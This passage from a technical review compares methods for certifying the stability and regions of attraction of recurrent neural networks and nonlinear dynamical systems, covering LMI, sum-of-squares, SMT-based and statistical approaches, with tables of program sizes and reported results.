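The additive form covers echo state networks, whose recurrent weights stay at fixed random values while training adjusts only the output map. The network in the pH test is an echo state network, and without input it reduces to x⁺ = σ(Wx), with A = 0. The form also covers shallow autoregressive networks, which use one hidden layer to predict the next output from a list of past inputs and outputs. Their A only shifts the list by one place, so all its eigenvalues are zero.

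In both cases the linear part is stable, so the lemma does not prevent a global proof for the network alone. It becomes an obstacle when one adds an integrator or trains a general matrix A and it turns out unstable. A network with A = 0 may still have several equilibria, and then only a regional proof is possible.

This LMI approach does not apply to gated networks, because the products in their updates raise V(c⁺) to degree four, which is too high for an LMI in the state and the activations. La Bella and colleagues leave controllers with LSTM or GRU cells to future work. For JANET, the options are the SOS programs or simple conditions on the weights that prove global convergence.

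### Constraints made for ReLU

ReLU networks fit the additive form, but their local sectors are no tighter than the global one, because on any interval around zero, however small, ReLU has slope 0 on one side and slope 1 on the other.

A ReLU network without biases has no bounded region of attraction. ReLU satisfies max(0, βv) = β·max(0, v) for every β > 0, so scaling the starting state scales the entire trajectory. If the origin attracts some small ball, it attracts every state, because any starting state can be scaled down into the ball. Local and global asymptotic stability are therefore equivalent. Biases break this scaling property, so a network with biases can have a bounded region of attraction.

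*Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studies networks without biases. It proves global stability and bounds the gain, which is the largest ratio of output size to input size, with both signals measured over all time. The quadratic constraints combine the exact description of ReLU with products of the ReLU inequalities for pairs of neurons, as in the SOS programs.

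They also combine N consecutive time steps into one. V then only has to decrease from the start to the end of the N steps, and the constraints can pair activations from different steps. The number of states stays the same, but the number of activations in the LMI grows with N.

One test has a single ReLU in a feedback loop with two states, and asks how far one can turn up the loop's gain before the proof fails:

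| Steps in the window | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU constraints | 0.65 | 0.65 | 4.30 | 33.5 | 181.5 |
| Slope between 0 and 1 only | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

A proof that uses only the slope cannot establish stability above a gain of 1.087, because the identity function also has a slope between 0 and 1 and makes the loop unstable at that gain. The ReLU constraints exclude the identity, so proofs that use them can cover much higher gains. In 20 simulations at a gain of 100, every trajectory converged. Another test bounds the amplification from input to output in a system with four states and two ReLUs. The bound fell from 7.56 with one step to 3.13 with six, and each calculation took at most 1.25 seconds.

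*A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints For Repeated ReLU* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes every quadratic inequality that a layer of n ReLUs satisfies. Only ReLU and min(0, v) satisfy them all. Quadratic constraints cannot distinguish these two functions, because reversing the signs of all inputs and outputs turns one into the other but leaves a quadratic form unchanged. The full set needs one condition for each of the 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive neurons, so it suits only small layers. In a test with four ReLUs, it gave lower gain bounds than the standard constraints.

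Their later paper links time steps in a different way. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, attach a memory of the last N inputs and outputs to the network and use inequalities that hold for running totals over time. V then depends on the stored values as well as on the state. On an example with two ReLUs, the upper bounds on the gain were:

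| Past steps in memory | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, with memory | 4.017 | 1.554 | 1.300 | 1.136 |
| ReLU, combined steps | 4.017 | 3.761 | 3.410 | 2.357 |
| Slope only, with memory | 14.22 | 1.787 | 1.698 | 1.698 |

Remembering one step improves the bound more than combining four steps does. Adding memory can never worsen the best bound, because the certificate need not use the extra values. In this example, computing time rises modestly, from 0.8 seconds for the longest horizon to 1.3 seconds with memory.

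None of the three papers computes a region of attraction. For a ReLU network with biases, one could combine such constraints with the regional method of Yin and colleagues, who already use constraints with memory. Their ellipsoid is defined over both the system's states and the values stored in that memory. The stored values start at zero, so the inner estimate of the region of attraction is the slice of the ellipsoid where they are all zero.

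### Regional extensions from 2025 and 2026

*Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties* applies the narrowed sector to the difference between two trajectories, to show that any two trajectories in the region approach each other. This helps when the controller has to estimate the network's hidden state from noisy measurements, because the estimate and the true state are two trajectories that should merge.

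This property is stronger than convergence to the origin and holds on a smaller set. In the scalar example with AlgSig, neighbouring trajectories approach each other as long as the slope of the update, 1.2 − 0.8(1 + x²)^(−3/2), stays below 1, which is true for |x| < 1.23, about a third of the region of attraction. Moving the target away from zero shrinks this set further, because the new equilibrium already uses part of each activation's valid range.

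The paper compensates for small certified regions by adding a predictive controller. At each step, the controller plans a sequence of inputs whose predicted end state lies in the certified ellipsoid. This enlarges the region of attraction to include states from which such a plan exists, given the disturbances and the limits on inputs and outputs. The ellipsoid only has to be large enough for these plans to reach it.

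Two other works treat feedback loops more generally. *A Lyapunov-Based Perspective on Absolute Stability* (2026) fixes the upper line of the sector and optimises the slope of the lower one, which an LMI can compute directly. If the sector holds only locally, the paper's theorem also gives an estimate of the region of attraction. In one example constructed for the purpose, a function that is only positive semidefinite recovers the exact region. The other quadratics in this section must be positive definite, so their estimates are limited to ellipsoids.

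*Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) first takes P from an LMI based on a local sector, then searches for the largest ρ such that V = xᵀPx decreases along the system's trajectories throughout the set V ≤ ρ. The sector no longer limits the size of the set, because the second step uses the actual change in V. For a network with AlgSig, the sampled SOS program addresses this second step. The program needs V in advance, and an LMI is a quick way to supply it.

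## Network size and tightness across methods

Shen gives no running times for the three trained networks, so the size of the semidefinite program is the best guide to how large a network the method can handle. The program's size depends on the number of variables that describe the network and on the certificate's degree.

### How the program grows

A JANET with N units has N states and 2N activations, for a total of 3N variables. With a quadratic V, the condition has degree four because the gates multiply signals before V squares them. The Gram matrix then has C(3N+2, 2) rows, about 4.5N², and matching coefficients gives C(3N+4, 4) equations, about 3.4N⁴. If V also depends on the activations, the program must describe two successive steps, which doubles the number of variables to 6N.

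| Units | Variables | Rows, one step | Equations, one step | Rows, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 35 | 28 |
| 5 | 15 | 136 | 3,876 | 496 |
| 10 | 30 | 496 | 46,376 | 1,891 |
| 20 | 60 | 1,891 | 635,376 | 7,381 |
| 50 | 150 | 11,476 | 22.5 million | 45,451 |
| 128 | 384 | 74,305 | 930 million | 296,065 |

The last row is the size of the networks that Shen trained for classification.

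The number of equations is usually the bottleneck. A standard interior-point solver factors a dense matrix with one row and column per equation. For ten units, this matrix takes 17 GB in double precision, which fits on a good workstation. For 20 units, which give 60 variables, it takes 3.2 TB. A two-step description of the ten-unit network also has 60 variables, so it runs into the same limit.

Lowering the degree to two would shrink the two-step matrix for ten units to 61 rows, but such a program cannot verify a JANET. The update has to enter the proof as equations, and at degree two their multipliers can only be constants. Each equation contains an entry of c⁺ as a linear term. The final polynomial must be a sum of squares that is zero at the origin, so it has no linear terms. The sector inequalities are purely quadratic and can't cancel the linear terms from the update. The saturation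 and shifted-sector bounds hold strictly at the origin, which forces their constant multipliers to be zero. The update's multipliers must therefore also be zero, so nothing in the proof connects one step to the next.

In an additive network the update is linear. Substituting it into V keeps the degree at two, so LMIs are enough. The same substitution in a ten-unit JANET leaves 50 variables and, at degree four, a matrix with 1,326 rows.

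### Leaving monomials out

Most of the 496 monomials for ten units do not appear in V(c⁺). Each new entry of c is a combination of c, τ_c, cτ_f and τ_fτ_c for the same unit, so four monomials per unit are enough to express the drop in V. This gives 40 rows for ten units, and the number of rows grows in proportion to N.

For one unit with a candidate weight w between −1 and 1, these four monomials are also enough for a proof. With V = c² and f = ½(1 + τ_f),

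V(c) − V(c⁺) = (1 − f)(c² − τ_c²) + f(1 − f)(c − τ_c)².

Both terms are non-negative, because f lies between 0 and 1 and |τ_c| is at most |wc|. To turn this into an SOS certificate, one multiplies the sector inequality for τ_c and the saturation inequality for τ_f by suitable squares and adds a multiple of their product. The main Gram matrix then needs 4 rows instead of 10. With more units, the matrix W_c mixes the states, and a program with only 40 rows may be infeasible even when the full program is feasible. One can start from the short list of monomials and add more until the program is feasible.

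Sparse weights offer another way to reduce the number of unknowns. Suppose the ten units form a chain in which each one receives signals only from itself and its neighbours. Eight overlapping groups of three units then contain every interaction. Each group has nine variables and a matrix with 55 rows, so the eight matrices together have 12,320 unknowns, about a tenth of the 123,256 in the full matrix. This reduction also requires V to be a sum of terms that each involve only one group. Training normally produces dense weights, so an engineer would have to impose the sparsity during training or prune the network before verifying it.

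A third option keeps all the monomials but restricts the Gram matrix. A symmetric matrix is diagonally dominant if every diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Such a matrix is positive semidefinite, and the condition is linear, so a linear program can replace the SDP. A less strict version allows sums of positive semidefinite matrices that are each nonzero only in two rows and the corresponding two columns. This gives a second-order cone program, which also takes less computation than an SDP.

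The earlier example x⁺ = (x + tanh x)/3 shows the effect of the restriction. With the multiplier 1, the proof used the polynomial (32x² − 17xz + 5z²)/9, whose matrix is not diagonally dominant because 5 is less than 17/2. With the multiplier 2, the polynomial becomes (32x² − 26xz + 14z²)/9, and 14 is more than 13, so a linear program can find this proof. Some polynomials, including some simple squares, have no diagonally dominant matrix in the given coordinates. For example, every entry in the matrix of (x + y + z)² is 1, so each diagonal entry is less than the sum of the other two entries in its row. The same polynomial passes when written as u², with u = x + y + z. The result therefore depends on the coordinates, and it helps to choose ones in which V is close to a sum of squared states.

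With diagonal dominance there are still 46,376 equations, but each involves at most three entries of the Gram matrix, and linear programming solvers can exploit that sparsity.

### Three measures of tightness

A sum-of-squares program that runs can still return a small region. In two dimensions, researchers usually find the true boundary by simulation and report the share of the enclosed area that the estimate covers. For an estimate that reaches 90% of the way to the boundary in every direction, this share falls from 81% with two states to 35% with ten and 12% with 20. Sampling also becomes less efficient as the number of states grows. In ten dimensions, a ball fills 0.25% of the smallest cube around it, so only about 50 of 20,000 random points in the cube would land in the ball.

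A JANET's region of attraction may be unbounded, in which case any bounded estimate covers 0% of it. Comparing the estimate with the part of the region inside the cube where every |cᵢ| is at most 1 is more useful, since all trajectories end up in that cube. An estimate that contained the whole cube would prove convergence from every starting state.

One can also compare the certified level ρ with the smallest value of V at any state known not to converge. This requires no simulation for a JANET, because every nonzero solution of c = tanh(W_c c) is another resting point, and V at that point is an upper bound on ρ. In the scalar network with AlgSig, the multipliers limited the hand-made certificate to ρ = 21/11, or about 1.9, although the nearest failing states have V = 15. By contrast, the circle inside the Ninja star had the largest possible level for its V but covered only a third of the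 area, because V had the wrong shape.

The constraints can limit the region that a program can certify, whatever the choice of V. With β = 0.77, Shen's static bounds on tanh allow an output of exactly 1 for any input above 1.25, although tanh(1.25) is only about 0.85. At a state where every gate has an input above 1.25, the bounds allow every gate to be fully open. The update then reduces to c⁺ = c, and V cannot fall. No proof of strict decrease based on these bounds can include such a state, whatever the degree. A program might still prove that V never increases, but convergence would need a separate argument that the real gates stay below 1. AlgSig's exact constraints do not impose this limit.

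The third measure is the gap between the inner estimate and a proven outer bound, which contains the whole region of attraction. Only this measure guarantees a limit on how much of the region the inner estimate misses.

### Bounds from outside

Any closed invariant set that does not contain the origin lies outside the region of attraction, since trajectories that start in it stay there and cannot converge to the origin. In the scalar network with AlgSig, the states with |x| ≥ √15 form such a set, so the region of attraction lies within |x| < √15.

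For polynomial systems, a family of SDPs called the moment-SOS hierarchy finds outer bounds systematically. Khattabi, Tacchi-Bénard and Olaru (2025), in *Convex computation of regions of attraction from data using Sums-of-Squares programming*, adapt a version that Didier Henrion and Milan Korda developed for known dynamics in continuous time. It concerns the states that stay in a set X for a time T and are in a target set at time T. The program looks for polynomials v(t, x) and w(x) that minimise the integral of w over X such that

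- v never increases along a trajectory in X,
- v(T, x) ≥ 0 on the target, and
- w(x) ≥ v(0, x) + 1 and w(x) ≥ 0 on X.

If a trajectory ends in the target, v is non-negative at the end and at least as large at the start, so w is at least 1 at the starting state. The set where w ≥ 1 therefore contains every successful starting state. Minimising the integral pushes w towards 0 elsewhere, and the excess volume tends to zero as the degree increases. The problem is convex and needs no starting guess, unlike the bilinear search for an inner estimate.

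A fair comparison of inner and outer bounds needs the same time limit T and target for both, because an outer bound for a finite T can leave out part of the region of attraction. Khattabi and colleagues give an example in which the true system converges to zero from every |x| < 0.5. With T = 1 and the target |x| ≤ 0.25, only states with |x| up to 0.34 reach the target in time. A state at 0.45 also converges, but it reaches the target later.

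Khattabi and colleagues do not assume that the equations are known. They use N measured pairs of a state xᵢ and its rate of change yᵢ, and a bound M on how fast the rate can vary with the state. At any other state x, the possible rates y satisfy

|y − yᵢ|² ≤ M²|x − xᵢ|² for every i.

These inequalities are polynomial even when the system is not. The outer bound covers every state that some system consistent with the data could bring to the target. With three data points and M = 1, the bound in the example extends to |x| = 0.408, and two more points tighten it. An inner estimate is the complement of an outer bound on the states that might miss the target or leave X. The paper describes this method for inner estimates but does not test it.

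The unknown rate y doubles the number of variables, and time adds one more. The two-state test, with 50 data points and polynomials of degree ten, therefore has five variables and Gram matrices with up to 252 rows. At the same degree, a ten-state system would need 65,780 rows. A known RNN needs lifting variables instead of the extra variables for y, and the condition on v becomes v(t + 1, f(x)) ≤ v(t, x). Shen and La Bella and colleagues compute only inner estimates for their trained networks, so they do not bound how far these estimates are from the true regions of attraction.

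### Learned functions and exhaustive checks

Neural networks can represent Lyapunov functions whose level sets a low-degree polynomial cannot match. Training does not guarantee that a network satisfies the Lyapunov conditions, so a solver has to check it. Many researchers use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which searches a region for a counterexample to these conditions. One such solver, dReal, can handle tanh and sine. It divides the region into boxes and uses interval arithmetic to rule out those that cannot contain a counterexample. If dReal reports that no counterexample exists, the result is reliable, but a counterexample it reports may not be real because dReal checks it only to within a small tolerance.

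Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, train the network on an equation that determines the whole region. Let V(x) be the integral of a positive function ω along the trajectory from x. V is finite inside the region of attraction and infinite outside it. The function W = 1 − e^(−αV) squeezes these values into the range from 0 to 1, so the region is exactly the set where W < 1. W satisfies Zubov's equation,

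∇W·f = −αω(1 − W).

For ẋ = −x + x³ with ω = x² and α = 2, the solution is W = x², which gives the exact region of attraction, |x| < 1. An ordinary Lyapunov inequality has many solutions, most of which certify much less than the full region.

The training penalises errors in Zubov's equation at 300,000 random points. A quadratic function then proves convergence near the origin, and dReal checks that W falls everywhere between that small region and some level c. If the learned W were perfect, c could come arbitrarily close to 1. The levels that passed were between 0.64 and 0.90. Liu and colleagues compare the results with SOS Lyapunov functions of degree six:

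| System | Learned, share of true region | SOS, share of true region | Training time (s) | Checking time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol, μ = 1 | 95.6% | 94.2% | 494 | 973 |
| Van der Pol, μ = 3 | 85.1% | 70.9% | 502 | 442 |
| Two-machine power system | 82.5% | 18.5% | 473 | 3,375 |

The neural network has a clear advantage on the Van der Pol oscillator at larger μ, where the boundary is more angular. The result for the power system is weaker evidence against SOS, because Liu and colleagues replaced the sine in its equations with a Taylor expansion for the SOS program. They could have described the system exactly by treating the sine and cosine as extra variables with s² + c² = 1, as Shen and Tedrake did for their pendulums.

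The largest test has 20 states, which come from ten weakly linked Van der Pol oscillators. Liu and colleagues trained one function per oscillator and verified the system in parts. Training took 7.6 hours and checking took 13. They plot the regions for two of the oscillators but do not report what share of the 20-dimensional region they verified. They also verified a ten-state system as a whole, but the resulting region was smaller than one from a simple quadratic function. The units of a trained RNN usually all influence one another, so a solver would probably have to check it as a whole too.

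Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, train directly for the size of the region. Their V is a quadratic plus the squared output of a network with 512 tanh neurons. A grid point scores only if V decreases there and at every grid point where V is lower or equal. This rewards a large sublevel set, whereas many other methods reward a decrease at scattered points. After training, they bound V̇ by hand in a small ball around the origin and use dReal to check the grid squares in parallel. If a square fails, they drop it and all grid points with higher values of V. On two systems with two states, their method gave larger regions than quadratic functions did. They did not compare it with SOS or report percentages.

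*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write the formula for a candidate certificate, then sends each required inequality to an SMT solver or to an agent that writes a proof in the proof assistant Lean. The system verified certificates for 81 of 105 tasks, which include stability, regions of attraction and safety. SMT solvers alone confirmed all 41 certificates for polynomial systems but only 18 of the 40 for non-polynomial systems. Lean alone confirmed 34 of those 40, and the two together confirmed all 40.

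The benchmark also compares LLM2Cert with an SOS-based tool, SynNLF, on the eight systems that SynNLF supports. SynNLF found certificates for seven by its own criteria, but only three of these passed an exact recheck. LLM2Cert verified all eight. The four failures show that numerical SOS output needs the rounding and checking steps described earlier. They don't show that SOS regions are small, because Cao and colleagues verify a proposed region without trying to enlarge it. A trained JANET would also be a different kind of task, because a network with ten units has 200 weights, which leave little algebraic structure for a short formula or a proof short enough to write by hand.

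### Replacing the proof with a statistical bound

*SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) replaces the proof with a statistical test in order to handle more dimensions. The test checks whether the largest value of V̇ between a small, already certified set and the boundary of a larger one is negative. The method runs many random searches that climb towards high values of V̇ and records the highest value from each batch. It models these maxima with an extreme value distribution with location μ, scale σ and shape ξ. When ξ is negative, the distribution has an upper endpoint at μ − σ/ξ. If an upper confidence bound on this endpoint is below zero, the method accepts the region. It then adjusts the level of V by bisection.

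On the Van der Pol oscillator, an SOS program certified 95% of the true region. The statistical test, used in place of the proof, accepted 83% with the same V. With the simpler V that Zanotta and colleagues trained themselves, the test accepted 37%, so the choice of V mattered much more than the method of checking it.

They also measured the largest system each method could handle in ten minutes. SOS reached 20 states, neural Lyapunov functions with SMT solvers reached between 2 and 10, and the statistical method reached 500. However, the test system was linear, so solving one matrix equation gives a Lyapunov function for the whole space. The test therefore measures how long sampling takes and gives little information about hard nonlinear regions.

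The 99.99% confidence level also holds only if the random searches explored the region well enough, which the method cannot verify. The estimate is also most sensitive to errors in ξ in high dimensions, for which the method was designed. By the theorem in the paper, ξ equals −2/N for an ordinary peak in N dimensions, so the endpoint is μ + σ with two states and μ + 250σ with 500. With 500 states, an error of only 0.001 in ξ can move the endpoint to μ + 200σ or μ + 333σ.

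### Letting V rise for a while

Requiring V to fall at every moment excludes many simple functions. *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions* (Siegelmann, Paganini and Mallada, 2026) requires only that trajectories return to each sublevel set within a fixed time τ. "Recurrent" here refers to these returns, not to recurrent networks. For example, in the earlier network x⁺ = −x/2 − max(0, x), no polynomial in x alone falls at every step, but |x| shrinks by a quarter over any two steps.

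Under mild conditions any norm works in this way outside a small ball around the equilibrium, so there is no need to search for V. Instead, the method simulates trajectories. Let φ(t, x) be the state at time t after starting at x, and let L bound the rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate. All starting states within r of x approach the equilibrium at rate α or faster if, at some time t up to τ,

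e^(αt)(|φ(t, x)| + re^(Lt)) ≤ |x| − r,

and the trajectories are back in the region at that time. The algorithm covers the region with such balls and divides any that fail.

Siegelmann and colleagues compared their method with the SOS package SOSTOOLS on a fixed box, so the comparison measures the certified rate of convergence, not the size of the region. On the most nonlinear three-state system, their method certified a rate of 0.289 in 131 seconds, and SOSTOOLS certified 0.213 in 633 seconds. With two states, SOSTOOLS was faster but again certified lower rates. They also tested coupled oscillators with two to six states and plotted the certified share of the true region against running time, estimating the true region by simulating from 20,000 starting states.

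The number of balls limits the method. For d states, each layer of the initial grid has 3^d − 1 cells, and dividing a cell makes 3^d smaller ones. A ten-state network would need about 295,000 cells to cover distances from 0.01 to 1. In the largest-entry norm, an initial cell with half-width h has its centre at distance 2h. The right-hand side of the test is then h, and the left-hand side is at least he^(Lt). An initial cell can therefore pass only if L is negative, meaning that neighbouring trajectories approach each other from the start. If L is not negative, every cell must be divided at least once, and the ten-state network needs at least 17 billion simulations. Siegelmann and colleagues prove that the number of trajectories grows only with the logarithm of the precision near the equilibrium, but the number still grows exponentially with d.

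### Building the region into the model

One can avoid verification by training a model whose region is known from its construction. Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, do this for neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs), in which a network gives the state's rate of change. They train an unrestricted network f₀ together with a Lyapunov function V and a positive function ω. At every state, the model removes the part of f₀ that points along the gradient of V and replaces it so that

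V̇ = −ω(1 − V²)|∇V|.

V falls where it is below 1, stays constant where it equals 1 and rises where it is above 1. The model's region of attraction is therefore exactly the set V < 1.

The guarantee applies to the model, whose region of attraction can differ from the plant's. Harting and colleagues report accuracy figures for the three test systems that Liu and colleagues used, and these imply that the Harting sets contain between 94% and 97% of the plant's region. But on the power system, 3.3% of the states in the set do not converge in the plant. An SOS estimate that uses the true equations has no such false positives and doesn't need to learn the equations from data. The guarantee also applies to continuous time, but a computer runs the model in finite steps, which can carry a state across the boundary V = 1.

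Harting and colleagues object that a polynomial reformulation of the activations "increases the problem size and may introduce conservatism". The table of matrix sizes supports the first point. The second is true of Shen's bounds on tanh but not of AlgSig or ReLU, which have exact descriptions, so any conservatism in those cases comes from the degree of V, the multipliers or the numerics. Harting and colleagues' own architecture must be chosen before training, so it can't be used to verify an existing RNN.

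In their comparison with SOS, Harting and colleagues reuse the polynomial Lyapunov functions from Liu and colleagues but get different results. Their scores imply that SOS recovers 82%, 51% and 11% of the true regions, while Liu and colleagues report 94%, 71% and 19%. The Van der Pol oscillator's region is bounded, so the share estimated by uniform sampling should match the share of the area. The two papers must therefore use different level sets or measure them differently.

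### Does Method II scale further on recurrent networks?

The printed evidence does not establish Shen's claim that Method II, the sampled program for AlgSig, scales far beyond earlier methods for RNNs. The only RNN that Shen verifies with Method II, the satellite network, has 8 units, while the networks for Method I have 10. The satellite program has between 22 and 30 variables, depending on whether each unit has one activation or two, compared with 32 for the double integrator under Method I. The satellite result also needs rechecking.

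The large speedups come from the quotient-ring benchmarks, which contain no neural networks and in the largest cases used too few samples for a guarantee. For a ten-unit JANET, a guaranteed result needs almost as many real samples as there are coefficient equations. But Method II's advantages for RNNs are exact constraints, fewer multipliers and no line search. Measuring their effect would require running both programs on the same AlgSig network with the same V and reporting the time and the certified level.

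In later work on additive networks, La Bella and colleagues used LMIs to design controllers for larger networks, with up to 50 units, but only for quadratic V and without gates.

### Side by side

No common benchmark exists for the regions of attraction of trained RNNs. The Van der Pol oscillator comes closest, but most papers verify its equations, whereas Shen verifies a network trained to imitate it, and the network's region may be quite different. Even among papers that verify the equations, the methods rank differently. Liu and colleagues find that a learned function gives a slightly tighter bound than SOS at μ = 1, while Zanotta and colleagues find SOS tighter than every alternative they tried, including networks trained on Zubov's equation.

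In the table, "RNN" marks results on recurrent networks. "Feedforward" marks controllers without memory, and "equations" marks systems given by formulas or measured data.

| Method | Guarantee | Systems allowed | Largest reported case | Evidence of tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOS with bounds on tanh (Shen, Method I) | Proof, after exact rounding | Additive and gated RNNs | RNN: 10-unit model; the 12-state control loop is doubtful | One plot per network |
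| Sampled SOS (Shen, Method II) | Proof, if samples suffice | RNNs with AlgSig | RNN: 8 units in a 14-state loop, needs rechecking | Two slices of one region |
| SOS with V depending on activations (Korda) | Global proof | ReLU networks | Feedforward: 500 neurons with 10 states, or 10 neurons with 50 | Certified every stable random system |
| SOS with an invariant set (Detailleur and colleagues) | Regional proof, after exact rounding | Activations with polynomial descriptions | Feedforward: 12 neurons, 2 states | Plot, no share of the true region |
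| LMIs with local sectors (La Bella and colleagues) | Regional proof, ellipsoids only | Additive RNNs | RNN: 50 units | No comparison with the true region |
| Moment-SOS (Khattabi and colleagues) | Outer bound for a finite time | Unknown systems with a known bound M | Equations: 2 states | Plots against the true region |
| Zubov network with SMT (Liu and colleagues) | Regional proof | Smooth differential equations | Equations: 10 states at once, 20 in parts | 83% to 96% with 2 states |
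| Composite network with SMT (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos) | Regional proof | Smooth differential equations | Equations: 2 states | Plots against quadratic functions |
| Language model with SMT and Lean (Cao and colleagues) | Proof for a proposed region | Systems with explicit formulas | Equations: 81 of 105 tasks | None, since it does not maximise the region |
| Extreme value statistics (Zanotta and colleagues) | Statistical, if sampling is adequate | Smooth differential equations | Equations: 500 states, linear | 37% or 83% on Van der Pol, depending on V |
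| Recurrent Lyapunov functions (Siegelmann and colleagues) | Convergence to a small ball, given accurate simulation | Differential equations with a known bound L | Equations: 6 states | Plotted share of a sampled region |
| Built-in region (Harting and colleagues) | Exact for the model, none for the plant | Neural ODEs trained in this form | Neural ODE: 2 states | 94% to 97% of the plant's region, with up to 3.3% false positives |
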